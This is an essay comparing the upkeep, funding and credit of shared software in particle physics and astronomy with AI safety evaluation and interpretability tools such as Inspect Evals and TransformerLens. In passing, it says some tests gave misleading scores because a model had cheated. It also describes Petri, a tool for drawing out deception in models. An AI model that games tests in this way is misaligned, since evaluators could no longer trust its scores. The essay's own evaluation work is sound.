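Influence in Geant4 depends on labour, whereas in ATLAS each institute has one vote. Under Geant4's *Collaboration Regulations* (2005), an institution that contributes two full-time equivalents (FTE) gets a seat on the Oversight Board, which monitors resources. Smaller contributors can combine to share a seat. Cash contributions also count, converted into FTE at a suitable salary. The Steering Board sets priorities, and each working group has one representative on it for every two FTE of effort, with a minimum of one. Users who don't contribute have no vote, but they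 can argue for what they need at an open Technical Forum.

Geant4's *Oversight Board* page lists suppliers including CERN, the European Space Agency, Fermilab and national research bodies in Italy, France, Japan and Britain. Geant4 has 157 members and 36 "contributors", a newer status meant to make joining easier. Together they expected to give about 36 FTE in 2025, an average of just under one day a week each. People declare these figures themselves and nobody audits them, so the true total may be lower, given how often CLAS found inflated hours.

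Some of the individual shares are very small. Canal, Genser and Jun (2024) reported in *Geant4 and Related Projects* that eight people at Fermilab contributed a total of 3.54 FTE, including 1.4 FTE for research and development. Four of them shared 0.04 FTE, or about 20 hours a year each, for work on physics lists, the sets of physics models that users choose from.

Under the agreement, users are expected to provide part of the support themselves. Geant4's *Contacting Us* page directs questions to the documentation and then to a public forum, and suspected faults to a bug tracker. Experiments can also name a contact person to deal with the developers. On an older Geant4 list, one physicist looked after both CMS and everyone outside the collaborating experiments. In October 2024 Ben Morgan, the deputy spokesperson, told members that only a few of them regularly answered forum questions, and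 that unanswered posts gave a bad impression. He also reported more than 28,000 downloads of the source code.

Large experiments get better help with Geant4 because some of its developers are among their own members. Stewart and Sexton-Kennedy (2023), in *LHCC Software Report*, collected the experiments' views for a committee that oversees the LHC experiments. CMS said it could adopt a new version of Geant4 only if a developer was fully engaged in the experiment. ATLAS's detailed simulation ran about twice as fast as in 2021, and ATLAS called close work with embedded Geant4 members crucial to the speedup. A large experiment therefore has a self-interested reason to pay for a developer, even though the software is free.

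A small experiment usually can't afford a Geant4 developer. *The Future of High Energy Physics Software and Computing* (2022) reported that most American support for these developers came through large experiments, which made long-term work harder and gave small experiments little influence over the program. *CompF2* (2022), a companion report on simulation, quotes physicists who said that common parts such as the physics models no longer received any American maintenance money. They called this "not sustainable" for small experiments. According to Canal and colleagues, the panel that recommends priorities for American particle physics has since proposed about $4 million a year for shared software and information services, but many projects would compete for that money, including Geant4.

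### Astropy's volunteers and grants

Astropy is a Python library for tasks most astronomers share, such as converting between coordinate systems and reading telescope files. Astronomers used to write this code for themselves. As a graduate student, Erik Tollerud once counted fourteen Python packages for coordinate conversion on astronomers' home pages. In 2011 he, Thomas Robitaille and a dozen or two others began to build a single library, incorporating software that the Space Telescope Science Institute had developed for the Hubble telescope and other missions.

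By July 2016 Astropy had 191 contributors, most of them graduate students and postdocs working in their spare time. In *The Astropy Problem*, Muna, Alexander and colleagues (2016) complained that nearly every astronomer benefited from the library and almost nobody was paid to maintain it. Using a program that estimates development costs from the number of lines of code, they put the cost of reproducing Astropy at $8.5 million, or nearly 23 developers working for two and a half years. Spread over the project's five years, that came to $1.7 million a year, which they described as the value of donated effort.

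The estimate is rough because it is based on what the code would cost to replace, not on the hours people worked. It includes code that paid staff at the Space Telescope Science Institute wrote before 2011, so the volunteers' share of the programming was probably worth less. But it leaves out documentation, tutorials and answers to users' questions, which often arrived within minutes.

The paper's account of why nobody paid is its more lasting part. NASA employees said they had to charge every dollar to a particular mission. Universities said their job was education, and observatories said theirs was to run telescopes and archives. Sky surveys had promised their funders scientific results, not software for the whole field. Muna and colleagues thought each position reasonable on its own, but together these organisations made up the whole of astronomy, and all of them depended on Astropy. *The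 Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes a similar gap in particle physics, where experimenters have money to analyse data and theorists have money for new calculations, but the software connecting them has no stable funding.

Muna and colleagues proposed a voluntary subscription, with larger departments paying more, to raise about $2 million a year. They also wanted every survey or mission costing more than $40 million to hire a full-time Astropy developer for about $150,000 a year. The survey could assign that person useful Astropy work but not work on its own private software. They cited as a precedent Starlink, a British project that had placed a developer in each astronomy department. They said Starlink lost its funding because larger departments wanted the developers for their own needs. When a host controls a developer's salary, it is hard to keep the host from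 controlling the work too, which is also the complaint about American support for Geant4.

The paper was not an official Astropy document, and its organisers deliberately did not invite some of the project's leaders to sign it. But *The Astropy Project* (2018), the project's own account, confirmed that Astropy still received no direct financial support for development. NumFOCUS, a nonprofit that handles money for open scientific software, had covered the project's direct costs. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation later gave Astropy $900,000, the largest grant NumFOCUS had administered until then, according to NumFOCUS's *Astropy receives 900k grant from Moore Foundation*. At Muna and colleagues' valuation, that would pay for about six months of the work.

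Even with the grant, Astropy still needed long-term funding for infrastructure, such as automated tests and the systems that build documentation and release new versions, according to *The Astropy Project* (2022). Astropy also has trouble hiring because it needs software engineers who know astronomy.

Astropy now decides openly how to spend its money. In its fifth funding round, for 2026, people who wanted money for a piece of work posted a request that anyone could discuss. Requesters could merge their requests with others or withdraw them. Final versions were due on 21 November 2025, and the project's voting members then had two weeks to vote. The strategic planning and finance committees used the results to choose requests and set budgets so that work could begin in January, according to Astropy's call. Adrian Price-Whelan later wrote in *Cycle 5 funding wrap-up & closing thoughts* that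 the link between paid work and progress on the project's roadmap could be clearer, and perhaps even measurable.

Small jobs still go undone. In October 2025, Lim looked for a way to revive Astropy's broken nightly speed tests, which show whether a change has made the code slower (Lim, *Astropy Nightly Benchmark*, 2025). Lim very roughly estimated that the computers would cost $100 to $300 a month, so the obstacle was probably a shortage of people with time to set the tests up again.

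### Credit through citations

Physicists who maintain ATLAS's tracking software sign ATLAS papers, but those who maintain Geant4 sign the papers that rely on it only if they also belong to the experiment. Geant4's maintainers get credit when people cite a paper about the software. The main one, *Geant4* (Agostinelli, Allison and colleagues, 2003), has 24,128 citations in one online listing. Canal and colleagues gave a lower total in March 2024, just over 18,200 for that paper and its two successors combined, so a count means little without the name of the index.

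Few discoveries in physics have been cited as often as this paper. The citations are good evidence of the program's value but much weaker evidence about any one maintainer. The list of authors stopped growing in 2003, and physicists cite the paper under Agostinelli's name because the order is alphabetical. Later general papers appeared in 2006 and 2016. In December 2025 the Steering Board discussed authorship for a fourth and expected to publish it in late 2026, according to Geant4's *Public Minutes of 143rd Steering Board, 18 December 2025* (2025). By July it thought this unlikely, according to Geant4's *Public Minutes of the 145th Steering Board, July 9th, 2026* (2026). Someone who joined in 2017 could have maintained the code for nine years without being an author on a general paper.

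The Steering Board approves the author lists of papers about Geant4 work, but newcomers may not know how to qualify. In *Report of the Early Career Researchers Committee*, Pezzotti (2023) proposed an induction day to answer questions such as whether contributing code would make someone an author of future Geant4 papers, and whether members had to do service tasks.

Citations understated Astropy's use. By 2016 its paper had about 400, and Muna and colleagues thought that nearly ten times as many people used the library as cited it. They warned that working on Astropy hurt early-career astronomers' job prospects, because hiring committees ignored that work and it left them with fewer research papers. Their warning is plausible, but they offered no hiring data.

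Some sky surveys credit infrastructure workers through both authorship and citations. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS), which maps galaxies and stars, keeps a list of "builders". According to SDSS's *Builders of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey*, a builder must have given at least two years of effort to the survey's infrastructure through data-processing software, hardware, leadership or fundraising. SDSS policy gives every builder an automatic right to sign every scientific and data release paper. The fourth phase of the survey had a similar status called "architect". In the current phase, papers must also cite those describing the instruments, software and calibration, according to SDSS's *Publication Policy*.

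LSST DESC is a collaboration that will study dark energy with a new telescope in Chile. Its *DESC Builder Status Policy* counts community building as well as writing software toward builder status. Builders can join the author list of any key paper, but they have no blanket right to sign the collaboration's other papers.

Builder status rewards past work for longer than ATLAS authorship does, since ATLAS removes members from its author list a year after they leave. A survey can offer builder status because it controls its unreleased data and the papers based on them. Astropy's maintainers can ask astronomers to cite the library, but they can't require astronomers to list them as authors.

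### When maintainers leave

Geant4's leaders consider the loss of experts the biggest danger to the program. In its contribution to the 2023 LHC report, the collaboration warned that most core developers would no longer be active when the upgraded collider was running. Hiring a replacement when somebody retires is too late, because a newcomer needs more than two or three years alongside the expert to learn the job. Replacing one short-term postdoc with another doesn't work either, since each one takes the knowledge with them when they leave. The collaboration rated the risk of losing expertise as very high for physics and moderate for the technical side.

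Geant4's age profile supports the warning. Pezzotti counted 41 members eligible for its early-career committee in 2023, about 28 per cent, while scientists without permanent posts made up about half of each LHC experiment's authors. The definitions differ, as Geant4's included anyone who had joined in the previous two years or finished their last degree in the previous ten. Canal and colleagues put the early-career share at 24 per cent the following year. Most young members also belong to another collaboration and often have little time for Geant4.

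Canal and colleagues reported that some widely used models of how particles such as protons interact with atomic nuclei had not been actively developed for several years, for lack of people. Basaglia and colleagues explain that when users donate code but can't commit to maintaining it, members of the collaboration take over. This keeps useful code from disappearing when its author changes jobs, but it adds to their work. Morgan (2025), in *Integration/Deprecation of features in the Geant4 Toolkit*, said that many features were now unmaintained or obsolete and proposed rules for adding and removing them.

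Geant4 created the early-career committee and the contributor status to bring in younger people. About ten people became contributors in the first year, and there are now 36. Other plans stalled. Verderi and Hahnfeld (2023) noted in *Introduction to plenary 3* that none of the internal seminars meant to pass on knowledge had taken place since the previous year's meeting. The Oversight Board has asked for a review in 2027, partly to judge whether Geant4 will be ready for the upgraded collider.

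Astropy can lose maintainers more easily than Geant4 in one respect, because no institution has promised the volunteers' time. Geant4's signing parties must at least tell the Steering Board promptly when their commitments change. The Moore grant was partly meant to keep core Astropy members who might otherwise leave, and to help users become contributors and then maintainers, so that the project would not depend on a few people.

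A proper handover, with three years of overlap between an expert and a successor, would cost $450,000 at Muna and colleagues' figure of $150,000 a year for a developer. A grant the size of Moore's would cover two such handovers.

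## How AI safety tools are built, paid for and credited today

Shared AI safety tools are free to download, as Geant4 and Astropy are, and their users have no duty to help maintain them. The tools are only a few years old, so no generation of experts is about to retire. But several depend on a handful of people, some of whom have been funded by grants of a month or two. The best-documented case is Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for AI models that the British government paid outside engineers to maintain. In May 2026, about eighteen months after the public launch, the maintainers stopped accepting code for new tests.

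### A test collection under contract

JJ Allaire created Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government and published the framework in May 2024. A researcher describes the tasks, the tools the model may use and the scoring rule, and Inspect runs the test on the model she chooses and logs each step. AISI worked with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute in Toronto to build Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for Inspect. Allaire (2024) explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing their own private versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the code without peer review.

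Arcadia Impact began managing the collection under a contract with AISI in January 2025. By September it had delivered work worth about £110,000, according to Arcadia Impact (2025), and had sometimes also paid contractors from its own budget. The collection then held more than 90 tests. Its users included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, and the research organisations METR and RAND. Some ran a familiar test before examining a new model, to make sure their own testing setup worked, and others used one to check a surprising result.

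More users and contributors meant more code to review and more faults to fix. The maintainers had promised a first reply to any proposed change within three days, follow-ups within a day, and a response to fault reports within three days. They calculated from past data that meeting these targets more than 80 per cent of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering time, apparently per week. They expected to have fewer than 45 hours.

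Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund 3.0 full-time equivalents, up from 1.5. AISI funded 1.2 because its budget was tight and the contract now had to cover value added tax. The contract was worth £53,000 for September to November 2025. Arcadia Impact asked for another $50,000 on Manifund, a website where "regrantors" give away donors' money. That would bring the three-month budget to about £90,000, enough for roughly three full-time people.

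It got the money, including $10,000 from Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research builds its own tests on Inspect, and the last $20,000 from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

Only one of the six people on the planned team, the technical lead Jay Bailey, was to work full time. One engineer was also contracting for Anthropic and had four to eight hours a week for the collection. Another worked for an Australian bank, and a third was finishing a degree. This is better than ATLAS's computing operations, where tens of people each gave two hours a week, but a team like this can still lose a fifth of its hours when one person gets busy elsewhere.

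Eight staff at the British and American institutes sent detailed feedback that September. Some tests crashed, and others gave misleading scores because of a badly set-up tool or because the model had cheated. An update to software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, had broken some tests, and such updates can also change a test's behaviour without anyone noticing. Users who didn't trust a test checked it themselves before using it, so several organisations were again duplicating work.

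### Checking a test

Most of the tests started as research code published with a paper. Contributors rewrote them for Inspect, and the maintainers had to confirm that each new version measured the same thing as the original. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how groups of five to ten volunteer engineers did this work over five weeks under one project manager. Each volunteer first wrote a plan covering the test's scope, scoring and verification, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. Volunteers then checked each other's code in pairs.

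For the main check, the contributor ran a leading model on the new version, and its score had to be within 5 per cent of the published one. Larger differences were fairly common, often because the original researchers hadn't published the exact settings, such as the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's answers.

Running a whole test can be expensive, so contributors often used a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10 to 20 per cent of the questions. This makes the comparison less reliable. If a model's true score is 70 per cent and the contributor can afford 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points either way, a correct new version would fail the check more than a quarter of the time, and one with a fault that shifts the score by 5 points would pass about half the time. Cutting false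 alarms to one in twenty would take about 320 questions.

Asking the same questions repeatedly helps less than one might expect. A model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so Abbas and colleagues run 100 questions ten times each and compare two sources of variation. One is the average variance between attempts at the same question, E[σ²]. The other is the variance between the questions' average scores, Var(x̄). They then choose a number of repeats, K, large enough that

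E[σ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

In the example above, the total variance of 0.21 might consist of 0.08 between attempts and 0.13 between questions. Asking each question five times would cut the variance between attempts to 0.016 and the standard error from 4.6 points to 3.8. Unlimited repeats would only lower the standard error to 3.6, so beyond about five repeats the money is better spent on new questions.

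Tests in which a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps, need a different check. They may contain only a few dozen tasks, and the model may fail all of them. Its score then matches a reference score of zero whether the tasks are hard or a tool is broken, so contributors had to read the logs to find out which. Abbas and colleagues hoped to automate more of this work, because each update to a test meant repeating the manual checks. They also saw a risk in their collection becoming widely used, since an error in it would spread to everyone who uses it, as the inverted calibration ratio did in LIGO.

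### Tests stay with their authors

By May 2026 the collection had more than 120 tests. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons why the maintainers thought they couldn't go on in the same way. First, all the tests were in one software package, and different tests could need different versions of the same component. Fixing each component at a single version caused conflicts, but leaving the versions open meant that results could change over time. Second, users wanted reliable tests, which required thorough checking, but requiring it for every contribution put off contributors and took more time than the maintainers could give as the number of tests grew.

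Since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept the code for new tests in their own public repositories and sent the maintainers a short file describing each test. The file points to one exact version of the code, so if a contributor changes the code later, users of the register still get the listed version until someone updates the entry. The maintainers compare their decision with Helm's. Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, replaced its shared collection of installation packages with a searchable index after the collection also grew too large.

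The register makes results easier to reproduce, and one test can no longer break another. It also lets people share tests that would not have passed the old review. Most quality checks no longer block an entry and instead give users information about it, although the maintainers have considered adding a minimum standard.

This arrangement hurts users once a test's author loses interest. Arcadia Impact had presented the collection as an alternative to running unmaintained research code from scattered repositories, but new tests are again kept in scattered repositories. A doctoral student who registers a test in her final year may have no time to fix it two years later. The older tests remain in the package, and its maintainers still look after them.

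Responsibility for the collection has also moved. Jay Bailey mentioned on an online forum that the team was restructuring and that he wasn't sure about its hiring. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the package page for the 25 September release, now lists the maintainer as Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating advanced AI. The page still lists AISI as the package's author. Under the rules on the page, only people the maintainers have approved in advance may submit code changes, but others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them.

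The underlying framework, Inspect, has stayed more open, and by AISI's account it has more than 240 contributors. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken months to build. METR runs its evaluations on a platform it built on top of Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also notes that moving existing tests could take weeks, and that the maintainers of an outside framework might not prioritize the features Apollo needs. METR deals with the second problem by contributing code to Inspect, much as the large LHC experiments have Geant4 developers among their own members.

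### TransformerLens and its maintainers

Researchers use TransformerLens to record and change the activity inside a language model. Nanda created the library and later withdrew from the work. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Bryce Meyer introduced himself to users as an engineer with nearly 15 years' experience. With that release, he removed a recently added component that overlapped with the SAELens library and directed its users to SAELens.

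Small grants paid for much of Meyer's work. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list a $50,000 stipend that Meyer received in August 2023 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund mostly concerned with AI risk. That was about 1 per cent of what the fund paid out from May 2023 to March 2024. The fund had meanwhile decided to be stricter about interpretability grants, because other funders had entered the field. That may have been right for research projects, but it is less clear that the new money was reaching the people who maintained the software.

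Meyer (2025) asked for $10,000 to work on the library for two months, and $3,000 for a colleague he was mentoring. He wrote that $30,000 would let him manage it for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that he apply, paid for the two months and declared a conflict of interest because several of Nanda's projects would benefit. A supporter commented that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo. Meyer later reported that he had full-time funding until the end of the year.

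His application was for a new feature. Until then, TransformerLens had a single implementation of the transformer, the design behind most language models, and someone had to translate each new model into it. Interpretability code then worked on every translated model without changes. But the translations took a lot of work, and requests for missing models piled up. Any mistake in a translation also made the library's copy behave differently from the real model.

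The new component, TransformerBridge, keeps the model's own published code and adds an adapter that records which part of that code is the attention layer, which is the normalisation, and so on. Researchers can still stop the model at the same named points to read or replace its activity. Version 2 had launched with support for about two dozen model families. Version 3 launched with support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, according to Larson (2026) in *TransformerLens 3.0*. An automated suite compares each adapter's output with the original model's and publishes the results.

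Version 3 also changed a default that affects research results. The old loading function adjusted a model's weights, for example by centring some of them, which makes the internal values easier to compare and leaves the model's predictions essentially unchanged. The new function keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the adjustment. A researcher repeating an old experiment may therefore get different internal values from the same model, though neither version is faulty. Larson's release notes explain how to restore the old behaviour, but people who skip them may not realise why their values have changed.

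Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. The two had worked together in an earlier job, and Larson had been contributing since the previous autumn. That gave them a few months of overlap, whereas Geant4's leaders want more than two or three years. A library of adapters is presumably quicker to learn than a set of nuclear physics models, and Meyer stayed available while Larson finished the release. But it was lucky that Meyer knew a capable engineer willing to take over.

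### Neuronpedia and SAELens

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. They hope that each pattern will match something a person can name, such as references to a particular city. SAELens is a library for training and using sparse autoencoders. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up these patterns, see which texts activate them, and experiment with them.

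According to Manifund, two of its regrantors made grants in July 2023 of $2,500 to Neuronpedia, its first funding, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom for six months of research. Neuronpedia started as a game and later became open infrastructure for interpretability research. Bloom released SAELens and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for one of the company's models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use Neuronpedia, and several larger funders have since supported it. In January 2026 Neuronpedia announced new collaborations with the two companies and with the National Deep Inference Fabric, a public research facility.

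Manifund told these stories while raising money for its next round of regrants, and chose them because they had turned out well. They are good evidence that $27,500 can start something large companies will use, but little evidence of how often this happens, or of who pays once the tool is established and no longer attracts people looking for new discoveries.

The same few people also work on several projects. In June 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund paid for Bailey to spend six months on an interpretability project of Bloom's. Anthony Duong, who has maintained both SAELens and Neuronpedia, moved to Inspect in 2025. Experience spreads quickly in a group this small, but when one tool gains an engineer, another may lose one.

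### Other hosts

The National Deep Inference Fabric is closest to the LIGO model, in which one government agency pays for a shared facility. The US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern University $9 million for it in 2024. Its computers run open models that are too large for most university groups. Researchers use a library called NNsight to send instructions that read or change a model's activity, and they get the results back. Public money can pay for computing as well as engineers, which a two-month stipend cannot. But like LIGO, the facility depends on one agency's budget, and that agency nearly lost more than half of its funding in 2026.

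Companies also release their own tools. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, which automates conversations meant to bring out bad behaviour. A researcher describes a situation, such as an employee's assistant finding evidence of fraud. One model then plays the user and the surrounding world, while the model under test responds. A third model scores the transcript for traits such as deception. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, so Petri benefits from government-funded upkeep, and Inspect's users can run it easily.

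A company that uses its own tool every day has a reason to keep it working and can assign salaried engineers to the job. However, the company decides which faults to fix, which versions to publish and when to stop maintaining the tool. Outsiders can copy the public code and continue developing it, but then they need their own maintainers.

MLCommons, an industry consortium of many companies and universities, maintains benchmarks jointly. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in full in December 2024, grades chatbots on their responses to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Inspect Evals has no equivalent, and its maintainers have found it difficult to get results on other people's private test sets because each owner restricts access differently.

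The AI Evaluator Forum brings together organisations that test AI models independently of the developers, and works on standards. METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1, the forum's standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work, among the standards METR has contributed to. Such standards can set out what access testers need and what they should disclose, but someone else still has to repair the software testers use.

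### Papers, commit records and jobs

No safety tool has an author list nearly as long as ATLAS's. Abbas and colleagues presented their paper as a poster at a workshop of a large machine-learning conference in July 2025. It has three authors, all of whom helped manage the project for Arcadia Impact. The acknowledgements name four maintainers and project managers and thank the other contributors as a group, so most of the people who wrote the roughly 70 tests aren't named in the collection's own paper. They can point to their code, and users may cite the papers that introduced the tests, but other people usually wrote those papers.

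Code repositories keep a more complete record, because they log each change under the account that submitted it. In one Inspect listing on Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, the fifteen busiest accounts had proposed 1,316 changes. Three accounts proposed 1,000 of them, and two of the three appear to be Allaire's. The framework has hundreds of contributors, but a few people evidently do most of the work.

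These counts are easier to check than the hours that physicists declare for service work, but they measure accepted changes rather than time. A one-line correction counts as much as a month's work on a new feature, and one of the fifteen accounts belongs to a program that updates other software automatically. Reviewing someone else's change, answering a question or working out why a test crashed may not be counted. Duong reports in *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* that he wrote documentation and investigated faults that never appeared among his own accepted changes.

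Some projects name their maintainers on the front page. TransformerLens, for example, lists Meyer and Larson as maintainers and Nanda as creator. The Inspect Evals register lists maintainers for each entry, which makes it clearer whom to credit for a new test and who is responsible when it stops working.

Jobs are probably the most valuable reward. Bloom now leads AISI's work on model transparency. Matt Fisher started as a volunteer with Arcadia Impact's engineering group in July 2024 and became the main senior engineer on Inspect Evals the following January. Allaire later founded Meridian Labs, which develops evaluation software. Duong listed "career capital" among the goals of his grant application, and Arcadia Impact ran its volunteer groups partly to train people. Several volunteers also praised the quick, detailed comments they got on their code.

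A university physicist may struggle to get a permanent post for such work, but AI companies, government institutes and research nonprofits hire the people who do it. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of leading AI companies. These jobs make it easier to attract newcomers to safety tools than to detector hardware, but harder to keep them long. Nobody seems to have counted how many contributors get such jobs, so the known cases may have done better than most.

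### Small grants beside large ones

Duong's grants show how little money some of this work has received. He put his industry salary at about $15,000 a month and asked regrantors to replace as much of it as possible. Hobbhahn gave him $10,000 for each of the first two months. Duong then worked for five more months without pay while he looked for long-term funding, so his grants averaged less than $2,900 a month over the seven months. By the end of that time he had 56 accepted changes across Inspect's repositories, and Meridian Labs had based two of its own packages partly on his work.

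| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 2023 | $2,500 | First funding |
| Joseph Bloom, 2023 | $25,000 | Six months of research |
| Bryce Meyer, 2023 | $50,000 | Stipend for interpretability tools |
| Bryce Meyer, 2025 | $10,000 | Two months on TransformerLens |
| Anthony Duong, 2025 | $20,000 | Two months on Inspect, which became seven |
| Inspect Evals, autumn 2025 | £53,000 and $50,000 | Three months of maintenance |
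| The Alignment Project | £27 million | Research grants, with a first group of 60 recipients |
| Resolution, a research organisation | $160 million | Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant |

The two largest sums in the table paid for research. UK AISI and its partners raised the £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first round drew more than 800 applications. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made the grant to Resolution. Resolution had merged with Timaeus, a small research group that Manifund's regrantors helped start with $143,000 in 2023.

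Arcadia Impact wanted £90,000 a quarter for Inspect Evals, which is about £360,000 a year, or roughly $490,000 at the exchange rate implied by its own figures. That is about 1.3 per cent of the Alignment Project's money and 0.3 per cent of Resolution's grant. This suggests that the shortage in 2025 had little to do with a lack of money in the field, since several organisations that depend on the tests were well funded.

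Part of the explanation is that small funders prefer new projects. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF*, its managers wanted to do other work, and some of the grants they valued most created legal difficulties for the charity that housed it. EA Funds has launched a successor with about $1 million in initial funding. It will mainly support early-stage projects, typically with less than $150,000, and grants above $300,000 are expected to be rare. A year of funding for Inspect Evals would be too expensive for it, and a mature library would struggle to qualify as early-stage. Applicants do better if they can describe upkeep as something new, as Meyer could with TransformerBridge.

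Much more funding may soon be available. EA Funds cites an estimate that fortunes made in AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned philanthropic giving, and expects a shortage of organisations able to use it. Most of the closed fund's remaining balance will go through Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which donors choose whose judgement to rely on and split the cost of projects they all like. Its first round was to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. Individuals and companies can apply as well as charities, so a lone maintainer would be eligible. Cost-splitting could also suit a library used by a dozen organisations, if those organisations or their donors joined in.

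### What coding agents do

AI models now do some of the upkeep. When someone proposes a change to Inspect Evals, a language model reviews it first, and the contributor should address its comments before a person reviews the change. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the maintainers encourage contributors to use coding agents but require a human to review and test the code before submitting it. A proposal opened by an agent must stay a draft until its owner has read it. Contributors must also write their own replies to human reviewers, because the maintainers don't want to talk to an AI that isn't labelled as one.

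The register relies more heavily on agents. Simple programs check that an entry has the right format and points to an exact version of public code. For a new entry or a significant change, Anthropic's Claude then reads the code, according to the Inspect Evals contributor guide. Claude checks that each test exists and can run, that the description matches what the code does, and that the code doesn't steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency. An adverse finding blocks the entry, but the author can appeal and a maintainer can overrule the model. These checks don't establish that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, which the old review tried to do by comparing scores and reading logs.

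Larson is building a tool that has Claude draft the adapter for a new kind of model, and he hopes eventually to automate the whole job. This looks like a good task for an agent, because TransformerLens can already check an adapter by comparing its output with the original model's, and the agent can try again if they don't match. A draft of a new test can't be checked this way unless someone has published trustworthy results for it.

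Agents also take time to set up. Bailey wrote that work on them had taken most of his time in one quarter, which is a lot for such a small team. The work should be worth that time if it shortens each review. But agents also make it easier for outsiders to produce code, and a person still has to look at every proposal at the end. The maintainers haven't said why they now accept changes only from people they have approved. If an agent can write a routine repair in minutes, though, a stranger's log showing exactly how a test failed may be more useful to them than the stranger's attempt to fix it.

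## Which physics rules could work for safety tools

Shared safety tools have the same weakness as Geant4, because people who never help with upkeep can download the same code as everyone else. Anyone who borrows a physics rule for a safety tool has to find a new reason for people to follow it.

### Why physicists follow the rules

The strongest reason is that a group that falls out with ATLAS can apply to CMS but can't build its own Large Hadron Collider. A group that falls out with the maintainers of an evaluation suite can copy the whole suite in a minute and carry on alone, but nobody outside the group will fix the copy when something breaks. The scarce thing maintainers can offer is therefore their time rather than their code.

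Collaborations also control their data, at least until they release them. In AI safety, companies control the most advanced models, and whoever writes a secret set of test questions controls those questions. The people who maintain shared tools usually control neither, so they would need a partner to offer access to a model or a hidden test to people who help with upkeep.

Physics projects last so long that an institute that shirks its share of the work will face the same colleagues for years. ATLAS, for example, settled its governance in 1992 and is now rebuilding its detector for the 2030s. A test for AI models can become useless within months, once models solve it or its questions leak into training data. The package that contains Inspect Evals went from version 0.22.0 on 25 September 2026 to version 0.30.0 on 23 November, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0*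 (2026). CMS makes newcomers wait a year before they sign papers, which is longer than some tests stay useful. Frameworks and libraries last longer than single tests, so long-term rules suit them better.

Public agencies pay for nearly all of ATLAS and CMS, and their delegates sit on one board that sees every budget. Safety tools get money from a government institute, a few charities and some companies, which have no such board. Each can attach conditions to its own money, but none can make the others do the same.

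ATLAS and CMS compete to publish first, but neither sells anything. Many users of safety tools work for companies that compete for customers and keep their newest models secret. A company that finds a fault in a test may not want to share the log that proves it, because the log would show what an unreleased model can do. Rivalry makes it harder to agree on shared rules, but not impossible. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, has persuaded competing companies to pay for shared tests and to let each other inspect their results.

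### Service, quotas and fees

The maintainers of Inspect Evals can't require service work in exchange for authorship, because researchers who run their tests write their own papers and decide who signs them. The AI Alliance, a group of organisations working on open AI, lets organisations join its charitable arm without paying but expects them to give time, talent or assets to at least one working group. They get only membership in return, so they have little to lose if they contribute little.

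Conferences and funders have more leverage over individual researchers. A conference could ask authors to name the release of any shared tool they used and to cite its maintainers, as the Sloan survey asks of papers that use its instruments. A funder could ask the same in a grant's final report. This would take a few minutes and wouldn't get the tools repaired, but it would give maintainers citations and a count of their users. Refusing papers from people who had never helped with upkeep would go too far, because it would shut out students and newcomers.

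A labour quota requires knowing how many people use a tool, and nobody knows that for a free download, so a quota could only apply to organisations that sign an agreement. Even then, an engineer at an AI company might end up reviewing the tests used on her employer's models. She could safely repair the software that runs the tests, but someone else should approve changes to scoring.

Fees are easier to collect than labour, and rival companies already pay them for shared benchmarks. MLCommons' *Get Involved* page lists annual dues of $90,000 for companies with at least 500 employees and $18,000 for smaller ones, plus a joining fee equal to one year's dues. These rates predate an increase that MLCommons announced for June 2025. Academics join free. The Agentic AI Foundation is a Linux Foundation body that supports open AI projects. Its *Members* page lists gold membership at $200,000 and platinum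 membership, which guarantees a board seat, at $350,000. Organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation can join for $5,000 to $75,000, depending on their size, and approved nonprofits pay nothing.

Companies pay MLCommons partly for the right to an official result. Anyone can run MLPerf, its family of speed tests for AI systems, but only members and approved test partners may submit results for review, and everyone else must describe their results as unverified, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*. MLCommons owns the MLPerf name and sets conditions for using it. A trademark can therefore give people some of the same reason to support a shared tool that the author list gives them in ATLAS, even when the code is free.

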